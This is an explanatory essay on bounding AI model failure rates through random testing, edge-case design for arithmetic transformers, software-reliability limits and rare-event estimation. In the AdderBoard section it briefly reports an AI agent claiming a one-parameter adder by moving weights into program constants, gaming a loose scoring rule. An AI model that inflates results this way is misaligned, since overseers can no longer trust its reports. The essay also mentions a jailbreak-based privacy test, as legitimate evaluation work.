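When a domain is too large to test in full, a tester can draw questions at random and use the results to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. The known-good rule of thumb, a million questions without an error, is one such test. Passing it shows with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than about three questions in a million. In five-digit addition, such a model could still get almost 30,000 of the 10 billion possible sums wrong.

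### From clean answers to a limit

Suppose a model has failure rate p and a tester draws n questions independently. Each answer is right with probability 1 − p, so all n are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. For a limit with 95% confidence, the tester finds the p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, and rules out anything higher:

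(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3.0/n

This approximation, known as the rule of three, works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, and −ln 0.05 is 2.996. For a million queries with no failures, the limit is 3.0 × 10⁻⁶.

The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many repetitions. The probability that this particular model is under the limit also depends on how plausible a low failure rate was before the test.

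| Failure rate to rule out | Clean queries, 95% confidence | Clean queries, 99% confidence | Time at one query per second (95%) | Time for the five-digit addition model (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 | 50 minutes | 0.01 seconds |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 5 weeks | 11 seconds |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 95 years | 3 hours |

The last column assumes the single fast processor that could test all 10 billion sums in ten hours. On that machine, sampling to 10⁻⁹ is hardly worthwhile, because it takes about a third as long as the full test and could still miss nine wrong answers.

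Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more queries, but lowering the limit on the failure rate by a factor of ten takes ten times as many. The model also has to be much better than the limit to pass. To have a 95% chance of answering three million questions without an error, it must fail on fewer than one in 58 million.

### When some answers are wrong

A test with a few failures also gives an upper limit on the failure rate. The usual method is the Clopper–Pearson interval (1934). If the model fails k times in n questions, the upper end of the 95% interval is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time. The lower end is the rate at which k or more would occur 2.5% of the time. Because the method divides the 5% between the two ends, a million queries with no failures give an upper limit of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 3.0 × 10⁻⁶. A tester who cares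 only about the upper end can use the smaller figure, but should decide to do so before seeing the results.

The current version of the paper by Quirke and colleagues lists failures per million questions for 46 arithmetic models, with Clopper–Pearson intervals. Twenty-nine of the models had fewer than ten failures per million on each operation they perform, and 11 of those had none. For models that both add and subtract, the intervals are generally based on the combined count of failures on both operations, so they bound the sum of the two failure rates rather than each rate separately.

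The printed intervals for 3, 4, 5 and 10 to 13 failures are wrong, while those for 0, 1, 2, 7 and 8 agree with the exact method.

| Failures per million | Printed interval, per million | Exact interval, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.69 | 0 to 3.69 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.57 | 0.03 to 5.57 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.22 | 0.24 to 7.22 |
| 3 | 0.43 to 7.88 | 0.62 to 8.77 |
| 4 | 0.81 to 9.28 | 1.09 to 10.24 |
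| 5 | Four versions, with upper ends from 9.28 to 11.8 | 1.62 to 11.67 |
| 8 | 3.45 to 15.8 | 3.45 to 15.8 |
| 10 | 4.71 to 16.7 | 4.80 to 18.4 |

Some of the limits printed for larger counts are also wrong. A 14-digit addition model failed 199 times, and its upper limit is printed as 200 per million instead of the exact 229. One model that adds and subtracts failed 53 times in total, but its printed interval of 53.5 to 84.8 excludes that count. The exact interval is 39.7 to 69.3.

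Most of these errors wouldn't change anyone's conclusion, but the one for four failures does. Quirke and colleagues describe most of their addition models as more than 99.999% accurate, which means fewer than ten failures per million. The printed limit for four failures is 9.28, which is below ten, but the exact limit is 10.24. A million-question test can therefore support the claim with a two-sided interval only if it has at most three failures. (A one-sided limit for four failures is 9.15, which is just low enough.) Of the 29 models, 21 had at most three failures on each operation. The other eight may well be that accurate, but it would take a longer test to show it.

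With thousands of failures, the interval for the failure rate becomes narrow enough to test an explanation of the failures. A single-layer five-digit model failed on 12,621 questions in a million, which gives an interval of 1.24% to 1.28%. The two-column rule described earlier would fail on 1.35% of uniformly random sums, which is outside that interval, so either this model doesn't follow the rule exactly or the test questions weren't uniformly random.

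### What can make the limit false

The calculation assumes that every question is a new, independent draw. Suppose a tester splits a million questions among ten machines, and every machine starts its random number generator from the same seed. The test then covers only 100,000 questions, ten times each, and the limit is 30 per million instead of 3.

Templates cause a less obvious version of this problem. A tester might combine 20 phrasings of a question with 50 pairs of numbers to make 1,000 prompts. If the model's success depends only on the phrasing, 1,000 right answers amount to a sample of 20. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 14% rather than 0.3%, assuming the tester drew the phrasings at random.

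The testing software can also make one draw affect another when they should be independent. Chaudhary and colleagues require that no tool in a test keep memory between draws, so a language model acting as judge needs a new session for each draw and must not reuse cached replies. They also require each tool to behave the same way throughout the test.

The model must also stay the same during and after the test, because more training can weaken an ability it has already shown. An 11-digit addition model from Quirke and colleagues got two sums in a million wrong. They also took the weights of an addition model and trained an 11-digit model from them on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. That model got 11,066 additions per million wrong.

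Training a model to fix a known failure can introduce new ones, so queries it passed before the repair shouldn't count towards the new limit on its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair to ordinary software can also introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in the repair is to run the program for a long time without a failure. The case for starting the count again is stronger with a language model, because retraining can change every weight.

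Choosing among models by their results on one test also invalidates the limit. Suppose 46 models each fail three times in a million. Each has a 5% chance of answering a million questions without an error, so there is about a 90% chance that at least one does. A developer who released that model with a limit of 3.0 per million would be relying on luck. Rerunning the test on a single model until it passes has the same effect. With 20 attempts, one of these models would have a 64% chance of at least one clean run.

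A developer who has chosen one model from several candidates can correct for that selection by testing the model again on new questions, or by dividing the 5% error allowance among all the candidates. With 46 candidates, dividing the allowance raises the upper limit on the failure rate, after a million questions without a failure, from 3.0 to 6.8 per million. Quirke and colleagues published the counts for all their models, so readers can make this correction. Luck is a poor explanation for the 11 models that had no failures, because 46 models that each failed three times per million would produce only about two such results.

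A faulty grader can also make the limit false. Planting wrong answers among the real ones tests the grader. If it catches all of 3,000 planted errors, the rule of three limits its miss rate to 0.1%, provided the planted errors resemble the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini returned to their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and observed that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the test software and the grader now mattered more.

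### Test questions and real questions

A limit on the failure rate applies only to the input distribution that supplied the test questions. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. In 1993 they knew of no way to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another.

For a task such as addition, the failure rate in a test can be crudely converted into a limit on the failure rate in use. If no input is more than c times as likely in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most c times the rate in the test. But c can be very large. The accountant who checks that two parts of a budget add up to 100,000 uses only 99,999 of the 10 billion possible sums, so each of them is about 100,000 times as likely in the accountant's work as in a uniform test. A limit of 3.0 failures per million in the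 test then becomes a limit of 30% in the accountant's work. The limit is so high because a million uniformly random sums include only about ten that the accountant might use.

Most tasks also lack an obvious way to draw a random question. Lumos, the system from Chaudhary and colleagues, is a programming language for specifying how to draw one. A tester describes the possible scenarios as a graph. Its nodes might be questions or objects on a road, and its edges connect related nodes. The program picks nodes at random, turns them into a prompt, runs the model and grades the reply. After a set number of draws, it calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval.

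Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test two small models that read images, Llava-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, on simulated driving scenes. In the braking test, the program randomly either puts a barrier ahead of the car or leaves it out. A simulator draws the scene, and the model must say whether the car needs to stop. Because the program controls whether there is a barrier, it can grade the reply by comparing text. In the right-turn test, the road is always clear and the correct answer is always yes. A third test asks whether a building blocks the route, and the correct answer is always no.

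| Test | Model | Correct in clear weather (95% interval) | Correct in heavy rain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | Llava | 89% to 96% | 50% to 62% |
| Right turn | Qwen2-VL | 78% to 88% | 3% to 10% |
| Braking | Llava | 19% to 30% | 58% to 71% |
| Braking | Qwen2-VL | 49% to 61% | 79% to 90% |
| Building | Llava | 58% to 73% | 48% to 63% |
| Building | Qwen2-VL | 76% to 88% | 81% to 91% |

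The paper gives the sample size as 200 for each test, but Qwen2-VL's score of 83.2% on right turns in clear weather can't come from 200 draws, because each draw would count for half a percentage point. A score of 208 out of 250 would give both that percentage and the printed interval. This discrepancy is too small to matter next to the effect of the weather. A tester who had sampled only clear scenes would have put Qwen2-VL's accuracy on right turns above 78%, but in rain it was at most 10%.

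Chaudhary and colleagues call the drop a critical safety risk. That judgment is less certain than the numbers, because in one of the failures they show, Qwen2-VL recommended against the turn because visibility was poor. That answer is wrong under the specification, though some drivers would call it prudent. The interval measures how often the model's answers conflict with the specification, and people still have to decide whether the specification is right.

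Lumos can also estimate an average probability instead of the share of correct answers. In a privacy test, it put random combinations of jailbreak instructions (text meant to defeat a model's safety training) before a request for an email address. For each prompt, BEAVER then calculated lower and upper limits on the probability that the reply would keep the address private. Clopper–Pearson applies only to counts of passes and failures, so Lumos used the empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the spread of the sampled values to set its margin of error.

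With 50 prompts from each of ten distributions, the lower and upper limits averaged 39% and 90% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2, and 52% and 76% for Qwen-3. When Chaudhary and colleagues drew one reply per prompt with each model's default settings, the interval was 94% to 99% for both. They attribute the difference to decoding, since BEAVER covers every possible reply and the other test covers only those the default settings produce. The earlier 24% minimum leak rate for Qwen-3 therefore applies to unmodified token probabilities, and the rate with the default settings is at most 6%.

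### From a limit to failures in use

A failure rate of three per million allows an average of 3,000 wrong answers in a billion uses. This average doesn't depend on failures being independent, but if they cluster, some users may get far more wrong answers than others.

A small failure rate per step can produce a large chance of failure over a long task. If a task has m steps that fail independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. At three failures per million steps, that is 0.3% for 1,000 steps, 3% for 10,000 and 26% for 100,000. Even if the steps don't fail independently, the chance can't exceed m × p. Both calculations assume that each step's inputs follow the tested distribution, which is doubtful when earlier steps produce the inputs for later ones.

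A developer can also work backwards from the reliability a task needs to the number of test queries. To keep the chance of any error in a 10,000-step task below 1%, the failure rate per step must be at most about one in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about three million queries without a failure.

### Why testing alone falls short of ultra-high reliability

Engineers of safety-critical systems have worked backwards like this for decades, sometimes with discouraging results. Aviation rules call for fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours of operation, a figure Littlewood and Strigini defend as reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

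*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how much testing it would take to demonstrate a similar requirement. Its example is a control program whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. The program reads ten inputs a second, or 360,000 per flight, so its probability of failure on each input must be at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A program that only just met the requirement would run for 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years, and observing one failure is a very weak test of whether the program meets the requirement.

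Testing and repairing the program doesn't remove the difficulty. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years to find. Testing tends to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, leaving those that rarely cause one. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

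The argument has an exception that matters for language models. Butler and Finelli note that testing can show a system meets very high standards if the system handles few inputs in use and testers can run it much faster than that. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the 1.1 million years of testing would shrink to 16 months. They set such systems aside because their subject was real-time control.

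A small arithmetic model could easily fall within this exception. If a company used a six-digit addition model once a minute and wanted less than one failure in 10⁹ hours, the model would have to fail on fewer than one question in 60 billion. Showing that with 95% confidence takes 180 billion queries with no failures, or about nine days on one fast processor. Testing every six-digit sum would take seven weeks. At a tenth of a cent per query, testing a commercial model to the same standard would cost $180 million.

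There is thus no single failure rate below which testing stops working. Some readers credited Littlewood and Strigini with setting a limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per use, but in 2011 the two denied this and wrote that the limit depends on the system, the evidence available and the cost of collecting more. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, yet also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

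Designers can also require less reliability from the software. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time of the 1993 paper, they could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate safeguards.

### Combining tests with other evidence

A clean test is rarely the only evidence about a system. Bayesian methods combine it with earlier evidence by starting from a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called a prior, and updating it with the results. Littlewood and Strigini describe the prior by two numbers, a and b. They measure time in hours, but the same formula works for queries. After n clean queries, the chance that the next m are also clean is

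((b + n) / (b + n + m))ᵃ

To represent complete ignorance, they set a to 1 and b to 0, which reduces the formula to n/(n + m). After a million clean queries, the chance that the next million are all clean is one half, and the chance that the next billion are all clean is 0.1%.

With a = 1, b has the same effect as b clean queries that the tester has already seen. Suppose someone wants even odds of a million hours without failure after testing for only 1,000 hours. Then b + n must be a million, so b must be 999,000, which means 99.9% of the evidence comes from the prior.

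For conventional software, Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could justify such a prior. If a development method has succeeded in ten out of ten projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds in the next is 11/12, or about 92%. That is far too weak to support a claim of one failure in a billion. By 2011, they thought good development practice was better evidence about the probability that a program has no faults at all than about its failure rate.

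This idea suits a model with one narrow task, because a small addition model could be right on every input. But how much a test without an error adds depends on how often the tester assumes an imperfect model would fail. Suppose the tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is perfect. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely for an imperfect model, a million queries without an error raise the chance of perfection to 99.9999%. If an imperfect model would fail on one query in 100 million, the same result raises it only to 50.2%. The tester can't tell from the result which assumption is right, because a model that fails so rarely will almost always pass.

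Models trained by the same method can also have very different failure rates. Quirke and colleagues trained two six-digit subtraction models with the same architecture and number of training steps, changing only the random seed. One failed twice in a million questions and the other 3,889 times. A prior strong enough to replace billions of queries would therefore have to come from evidence about the particular model's weights.

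## Finding and testing the edge cases

Random sampling almost never produces some inputs, so testers have to work out what those inputs are and add them to the test deliberately. When a task has an exact description, much of the work of finding them is mechanical.

### Reading the cases off the arithmetic

The columns of an addition affect one another only through carries, so a tester can label each column by what it does to a carry: "start" if its digits sum to 10 or more, "pass" if they sum to 9, and "stop" otherwise. The labels determine where each carry begins and ends. Five columns have 3⁵ = 243 possible sequences of labels and ten have 59,049, so a tester can try every sequence many times. Testing each sequence with a hundred sums would take 24,300 questions for five columns and 5.9 million for ten.

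Subtraction works similarly. A column borrows from the column to its left if its upper digit is smaller than the lower one, doesn't borrow if it is larger, and passes on any borrow if the two are equal. In one of the possible sequences, every column is equal, so the two numbers are identical. The early model from Quirke and colleagues got this case wrong by putting a minus sign in front of zero. A tester who went through every sequence would have tried it without having to think of it.

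For a model that writes the leftmost digit first, the difficult addition problems have long runs of columns that sum to 9. These problems come in pairs, such as 55555+44445, where a carry passes through the whole run, and 55555+44444, where there is no carry. A test needs both kinds, because a model that always carried through a long run would get every problem of the first kind right and every problem of the second kind wrong.

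The difficulty also depends on the order in which the model writes the digits. If it writes the units digit first, it can work out each carry from the column it has just finished. For example, a column whose digits sum to 9 shows a 0 in the answer if a carry came in and a 9 if none did. In this order, a long cascade of carries repeats one easy step, without the model having to look many columns ahead. A list of edge cases for addition is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the output format.

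### Counting the rare sums

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 start a carry and 10 pass one on. A carry therefore runs from the units through every other column in 45 × 10ⁿ⁻¹ of the 100ⁿ sums of two n-digit numbers. For five digits, that is 450,000 sums, or 0.0045%, so a million uniformly random questions contain about 45 of them. For ten digits, the share is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a million questions have about a 1 in 2,200 chance of including any.

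*Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) gives the five-digit share as 0.002%, about half the correct figure. The error may have come from counting a+b and b+a as one question among the cascades but as two in the total, which would give that result.

### Dividing a test among classes

Suppose a tester has split the domain into classes that don't overlap. Class i makes up a share wᵢ of the input distribution, and the model fails on a share rᵢ of the class. The overall failure rate is then

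r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

For addition, the tester can find the shares by counting and only has to estimate the failure rates within the classes. If tests give an upper limit uᵢ for each class, then w₁u₁ + … + wₖuₖ is an upper limit on r. The chances that the separate limits are wrong add up, so five limits with 99% confidence each give an overall limit with 95% confidence.

If the model makes no errors, the tester can calculate a tighter bound on r. With nᵢ questions from class i, the chance of seeing no errors is at most e⁻ˢ, where s = n₁r₁ + … + nₖrₖ. That chance is below 5% once s exceeds 3.0. If M is the largest of the ratios wᵢ/nᵢ, then every nᵢ is at least wᵢ/M, so s is at least r/M. The tester can therefore rule out any r above 3.0 × M with 95% confidence.

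Only the largest ratio matters, so moving some questions from common classes to rare ones has little downside. The table shows this for a million five-digit sums, grouped into classes by the largest number of nines that any carry passes through. The limits in the table apply if every answer is right.

| Nines passed | Share of all sums | Questions, uniform test | Limit per million | Questions, divided test | Limit per million |
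|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.6% | 826,075 | 3.6 | 760,000 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 16.0% | 160,425 | 19 | 148,000 | 20 |
| 2 | 1.26% | 12,600 | 240 | 32,000 | 94 |
| 3 | 0.0855% | 855 | 3,500 | 30,000 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.0045% | 45 | 64,000 | 30,000 | 100 |
| All sums | 100% | 1,000,000 | 3.0 | 1,000,000 | 3.3 |

The divided test moves fewer than 8% of the questions. The overall limit rises from 3.0 to 3.3 per million, while the limit for full-length cascades drops from 6.4% to 0.01%. (Each class limit holds with 95% confidence by itself. For all five to hold together, they would have to be about half as large again.)

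Someone with a different mix of inputs can reuse the results by changing the share of each class. For the accountant who checks that two parts of a budget add up to 100,000, 90% of the sums are full-length cascades. The uniform test gave the accountant a limit of 30%, and the divided test gives 0.009%. This assumes that the model fails as often on the accountant's sums as on the other sums in each class, which the test doesn't show.

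Very rare classes are often small enough to test in full. The fast processor that needs ten hours for all five-digit sums could test the 450,000 full-length cascades in two seconds. It could test all 9 million sums in which a carry passes through three or more nines in about half a minute. At ten digits, the 45 billion full-length cascades would take about three and a half days, compared with 21 million years for all ten-digit sums.

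### Training on the failing cases

Quirke and colleagues identified three classes of question on which their models tended to fail: long cascades, subtractions with a negative answer, and subtractions of identical numbers. Negative answers make up almost half of all random subtractions, but they are an edge case because they need an extra step. The questions 10009−10000 and 10009−20000 look alike, but the answers are 9 and −9991, and the model has to determine which number is larger before it writes the sign.

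To fix the failures, they enriched 60% of the training data with such cases. Without enrichment, the 1.9 million random sums used to train a five-digit model would include about 86 full-length cascades. The 2.6 million used to train a ten-digit model would almost certainly include none, so the model would have to handle full-length cascades by generalising from shorter ones.

More examples don't reduce a model's final error if its architecture can't make use of them. In early experiments, extra cascades made training faster but didn't reduce the final error. The smallest design that reduced it significantly had two layers and three attention heads.

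*MicroAdder* gives another sign that enrichment works. In it, Zarechnev and Claude (2026) trained very small transformers to add ten-digit numbers (the second author is Anthropic's AI model). With a 0.3 share of carry-heavy problems, withdrawn whenever accuracy rose, only about one training run in ten succeeded. With a 0.8 share, faded out on a fixed schedule, all three runs did. If the true success rate were still one in ten, the chance of three successes in a row would be one in 1,000. But they changed the share and the schedule together, so the improvement may owe as much to the schedule.

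Adding extra edge cases to the training data doesn't undermine a test, but adding them to the test questions would change what the failure counts mean. Quirke and colleagues report failures per million questions but don't say how they drew the questions. The questions were probably close to uniformly random, because the single-layer model, which can't handle carries through two or more nines, failed about as often as it would on uniformly random sums. If even a tenth of the questions had been added sums with such carries, the model should have failed more than 100,000 times per million.

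A clean result on a million ten-digit sums therefore doesn't show whether the model can handle the longest cascades of carries. Such a test contains about 23 sums in which a carry passes through five or more nines, about two with six or more, and most likely none with seven or more. Evidence about the longest cascades must come from the separate validation set, which Quirke and colleagues built by hand to cover every edge case they knew of.

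Test cases written by hand can contain wrong answers. The examples of cascades in Quirke and colleagues' paper include 144+56=210, 54321+45679=1000000 and 44450+55550=10000, all of which are wrong. These may be misprints, but a tester who copied them would mark correct answers as failures. The reference program should supply the expected answers even when a person chooses the questions.

### A perfect score on AdderBoard

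AdderBoard is a public competition to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who runs it, first asked two AI coding agents for such a model and got ones with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. Zarechnev and Claude have since trained one with 57. *Infinity Machine* (Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, 2026) reports a five-parameter model that an AI agent designed in October 2026 in eight minutes for $1.05.

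Both models answered all 10,010 test questions correctly. Ten are edge cases, such as boundary values and the longest carry chains, and the other 10,000 are random pairs. The rules require 99% accuracy on the random pairs. A model that failed whenever a carry passed through three or more nines would still qualify, because it would get about 99.7% of uniformly random sums right.

A perfect score is better evidence, but even 10,000 random questions answered without an error only put an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate, which would allow 3 × 10¹⁶ wrong answers among the 10²⁰ possible sums. About 32 of the random sums should have a carry through three or more nines, and about three should have one through four or more. There is an 80% chance that none has a carry through five or more.

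That leaves the ten edge cases to cover the long cascades, and ten is too few. A carry through five or more nines takes up at least six of the ten columns, so each sum can contain only one. There are 15 combinations of starting column and length, so covering them all would take 15 sums. Some of the ten are also needed for boundary values and for long runs of nines that no carry reaches.

The current test can cover at most 17% of the 59,049 label sequences. A test with one sum for each sequence would be much better and would need only about six times as many questions.

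The random pairs also come from a fixed, public seed, so entrants can try one design after another on the same questions. This weakens any limit calculated from the winner's score. Using a new seed for each submission would remove that problem with almost no extra work. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan did try three seeds and found no errors.

None of this suggests the five-parameter model is wrong. It gets each carry from the digits it has already written, so a long cascade should be no harder than a short one. This argument rests on the model's design, though, so it would be nearly as strong if the model had answered only 100 questions.

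The competition also shows that a loose scoring rule can produce a misleading result. In its next session, the same AI system reported a model with one parameter, which it had reached by moving four of the five weights into constants in the program. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan then tightened the counting rule, and the total went back to five.

### Carries in larger models

General-purpose language models have the same weakness, at least at modest sizes. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, in *The Lookahead Limitation*, tested models with 2 billion to 9 billion parameters on sums of three-digit numbers. They wrote five sets of 100 questions, one for each way a carry can reach or fail to reach the hundreds column.

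Mistral-7B and two Gemma-2 models did well when the tens digits alone determined whether there was a carry into the hundreds. They struggled when the tens digits summed to 9 and the carry depended on the units. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the models use only the next column to predict a carry, and guess when that column isn't enough. The larger Gemma model did better than expected when the units did produce a carry, perhaps because it tends to carry when the tens digits don't determine the answer. A test made up only of these cascading carries would have overstated its accuracy.

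The one-column rule can't fully explain the larger Gemma model's 98.8% accuracy on the first digit. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule would get that digit right 97.4% of the time, but they treat all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. With uniformly random digits, a sum of 9 comes up 10% of the time, and guessing half of those cases correctly gives 95%. Always guessing "no carry" in those cases would give 95.5%, the best that any rule limited to one column can do. Even if the model made no errors elsewhere, it must have been right on at least 88% of the problems where the tens digits summed to 9, so it was evidently using some information from the units.

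A small change to the task can make an edge case common. When four numbers are added, the carry into a column can be as large as 3. Looking one column ahead is then not enough to determine the carry whenever that column's digits add up to a number ending in 7, 8 or 9. With random digits, this happens 30% of the time, compared with 10% for two numbers, where only a sum of 9 leaves the carry uncertain. In the experiments, accuracy fell steeply as more numbers were added together.

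Newer systems seem to need different hard questions. The commercial models that Bie and colleagues tested made scattered errors at borderline columns (those with totals of 9 or 10). A random ten-digit sum has about two borderline columns, but a tester can easily write a sum with ten. If each borderline column goes wrong 1% of the time, the random sum fails about 2% of the time and the tester's nearly 10%. Sums like the tester's would expose the weakness much sooner than random ones, even without a long cascade.

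### When the task has no formula

Testers can still be systematic on a task like summarising contracts, which has no digit pairs to count. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues describe a checklist for testing language software. It is a table whose rows are abilities the task needs, such as handling negation or names, and whose columns are types of test: simple examples with known answers, changes that should leave the output alone, and changes that should move the output in a known direction. In their user study, people with the checklist wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it. The method helps people remember what they know about the task, but it can't add abilities that nobody lists.

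Combinatorial coverage deals with features that cause trouble only together. Suppose a contract can have ten features, such as a second currency or a handwritten amendment, each present or absent. Testing every combination would take 1,024 contracts, but six well-chosen ones can cover all four combinations of present and absent for every pair of features. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) reports that failures in the ordinary software studied involved at most six conditions at once, and usually fewer.

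Testing only pairs of labels can miss edge cases. For example, about a dozen five-digit sums can cover every pair of labels in every two columns without including a full-length cascade, which needs the right label in all five columns at once.

A third approach tests whether a known change to the input produces the expected change in the output. Nobody can compute the correct summary of a contract, but if a tester doubles every price in the contract, every price in the summary should double too. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. It needs no reference program, though a model that is consistently wrong can pass.

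The two-column rule for addition would pass every check that a+b equals b+a, because it treats the two numbers alike. Checking that the answer rises by 1 when one of the numbers does would expose the error. The rule correctly gives 99,999 for 55555+44444, but it gives 99,000 for 55555+44445 instead of 100,000. The choice of relation matters more than the number of questions, and choosing a good relation, again, requires some idea of where the model might fail.

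### How anyone could know the list is complete

Goodenough and Gerhart asked in *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection* (1975) when passing a test would prove that a program is correct. They set two conditions on the rule for choosing test questions. The rule is reliable if either every test set it allows exposes an error or none does. It is valid if, whenever the program has an error, at least one allowed set exposes it. When a rule meets both conditions, passing any one of its test sets proves the program correct.

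The rule "test one sum for each sequence of labels" is valid, because every possible sum belongs to some sequence and could have been the one chosen. But it is reliable only if the model gets either all the sums in a sequence right or all of them wrong. A program that followed the two-column rule would meet that condition.

The counting model that Lee and colleagues tested on every input got 180 of the 222 lists in its failing class right. A tester who had identified exactly that class and drawn one list from it at random would have missed the fault 81% of the time. Whether a model treats every input in a class the same way depends on its weights, so analyzing the task alone cannot settle it.

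The analysis of the task can also contain mistakes. Quirke and colleagues give a formula for deciding, column by column, whether one four-digit number is at least as large as another. They define the basic comparison as "greater than or equal" in one place and as "greater than" in another. Under the first definition, the formula makes 1200 at least as large as 1300. Under the second, it makes 1200 smaller than itself, the same kind of error as giving −0 as the answer to 1200 − 1200. Edge cases derived from this formula would be based on a faulty description of the task. Comparing the formula with an ordinary program on all 100 million pairs of four-digit numbers would expose the problem almost immediately.

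For some systems, mathematicians have proved that a limited set of tests is complete. A sorting network is a fixed series of comparators, each of which swaps two values if they are in the wrong order. According to a theorem called the zero-one principle, a network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones also sorts every sequence of numbers. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan describes an AI-written program that checks a network with 31 inputs on all 2³¹ sequences of zeros and ones in about 15 seconds.

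One candidate sorting network had 179 comparators, one fewer than the record, and failed to sort just one of the 2.1 billion possible sequences of zeros and ones. Testing it on a million random sequences would have had a 99.95% chance of missing the fault.

The theorem holds because comparators only compare and swap. A language model trained to sort could pass the same 2.1 billion tests and still fail on a list of other numbers, since it need not treat those numbers the way it treats zeros and ones.

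Without a theorem of this kind, random questions can partly check whether the list is complete. If a million random questions produce no failure outside the listed classes, then with 95% confidence unlisted failures affect fewer than three questions in a million. Random testing can still miss rarer failures. For example, if a model puts a minus sign on zero when it subtracts a ten-digit number from itself, a million random questions would almost certainly miss the error, because only one in 10 billion has two identical numbers.

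## Estimating failure rates too small to sample

Ruling out a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ by random sampling takes three billion queries without an error, which is too slow or too expensive for most models, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate such rates from far fewer queries.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, posed this as a problem whose answers they could check. Given an input distribution D and a token t, the task is to estimate the probability that the model M outputs t when x is drawn from D:

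Pr[M(x) = t]

The model always picks the most probable token, so only the input is random. Wu and Hilton chose tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. These tokens stand in for failures, though they aren't errors in themselves, because a method that can estimate the probability of a rare token might also work for a rare wrong answer.

The researchers used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings and English words. To measure the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then limited each estimation method to about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. In that many runs, random sampling has a roughly 50% chance of seeing a token with probability 10⁻⁵ at least once. For a token with probability 10⁻⁹, the chance is about 1 in 15,000.

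### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are common, then corrects for the change. If input x has probability p(x) in the original distribution and q(x) in the new one, a failure on x counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The total count divided by the number of draws estimates the original failure rate. The estimate is right on average as long as every failing input has some chance of being drawn.

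Suppose a model's only mistake is the one described earlier, a minus sign on zero when it subtracts a ten-digit number from itself. That affects one random question in 10 billion. A tester who suspects this fault can draw columns whose digits match 90% of the time instead of the usual 10%. All ten then match in 0.9¹⁰, or 34.9%, of the questions, and each failure counts as (0.1/0.9)¹⁰, or 2.87 × 10⁻¹⁰. In 1,000 questions there will be about 349 failures, which gives

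349 × 2.87 × 10⁻¹⁰ / 1,000 = 1.00 × 10⁻¹⁰

Chance typically moves this estimate by about 4%.

Now suppose the model also fails, for some other reason, on one in a million random questions, none of which has a matching column. The new distribution makes each of these questions about 3.5 billion (9¹⁰) times rarer. A test of 1,000 questions will almost certainly include none of them, and its results will then be the same as if these failures did not exist. The estimate will still be close to 10⁻¹⁰, although the true rate is 10⁻⁶. It is right on average only because one of these failures, if it did come up, would count as 3.5 billion failures.

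A partial remedy is to draw some of the questions from the original distribution. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) notes that importance sampling also works with a mixture of distributions. If half the questions come from the original distribution, failures the tester didn't expect turn up at half their usual rate, instead of almost never.

### Searching for inputs that produce the token

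In the subtraction example, the tester already knew which inputs to examine. Wu and Hilton's two search methods must use the model to identify which inputs make the target token likely.

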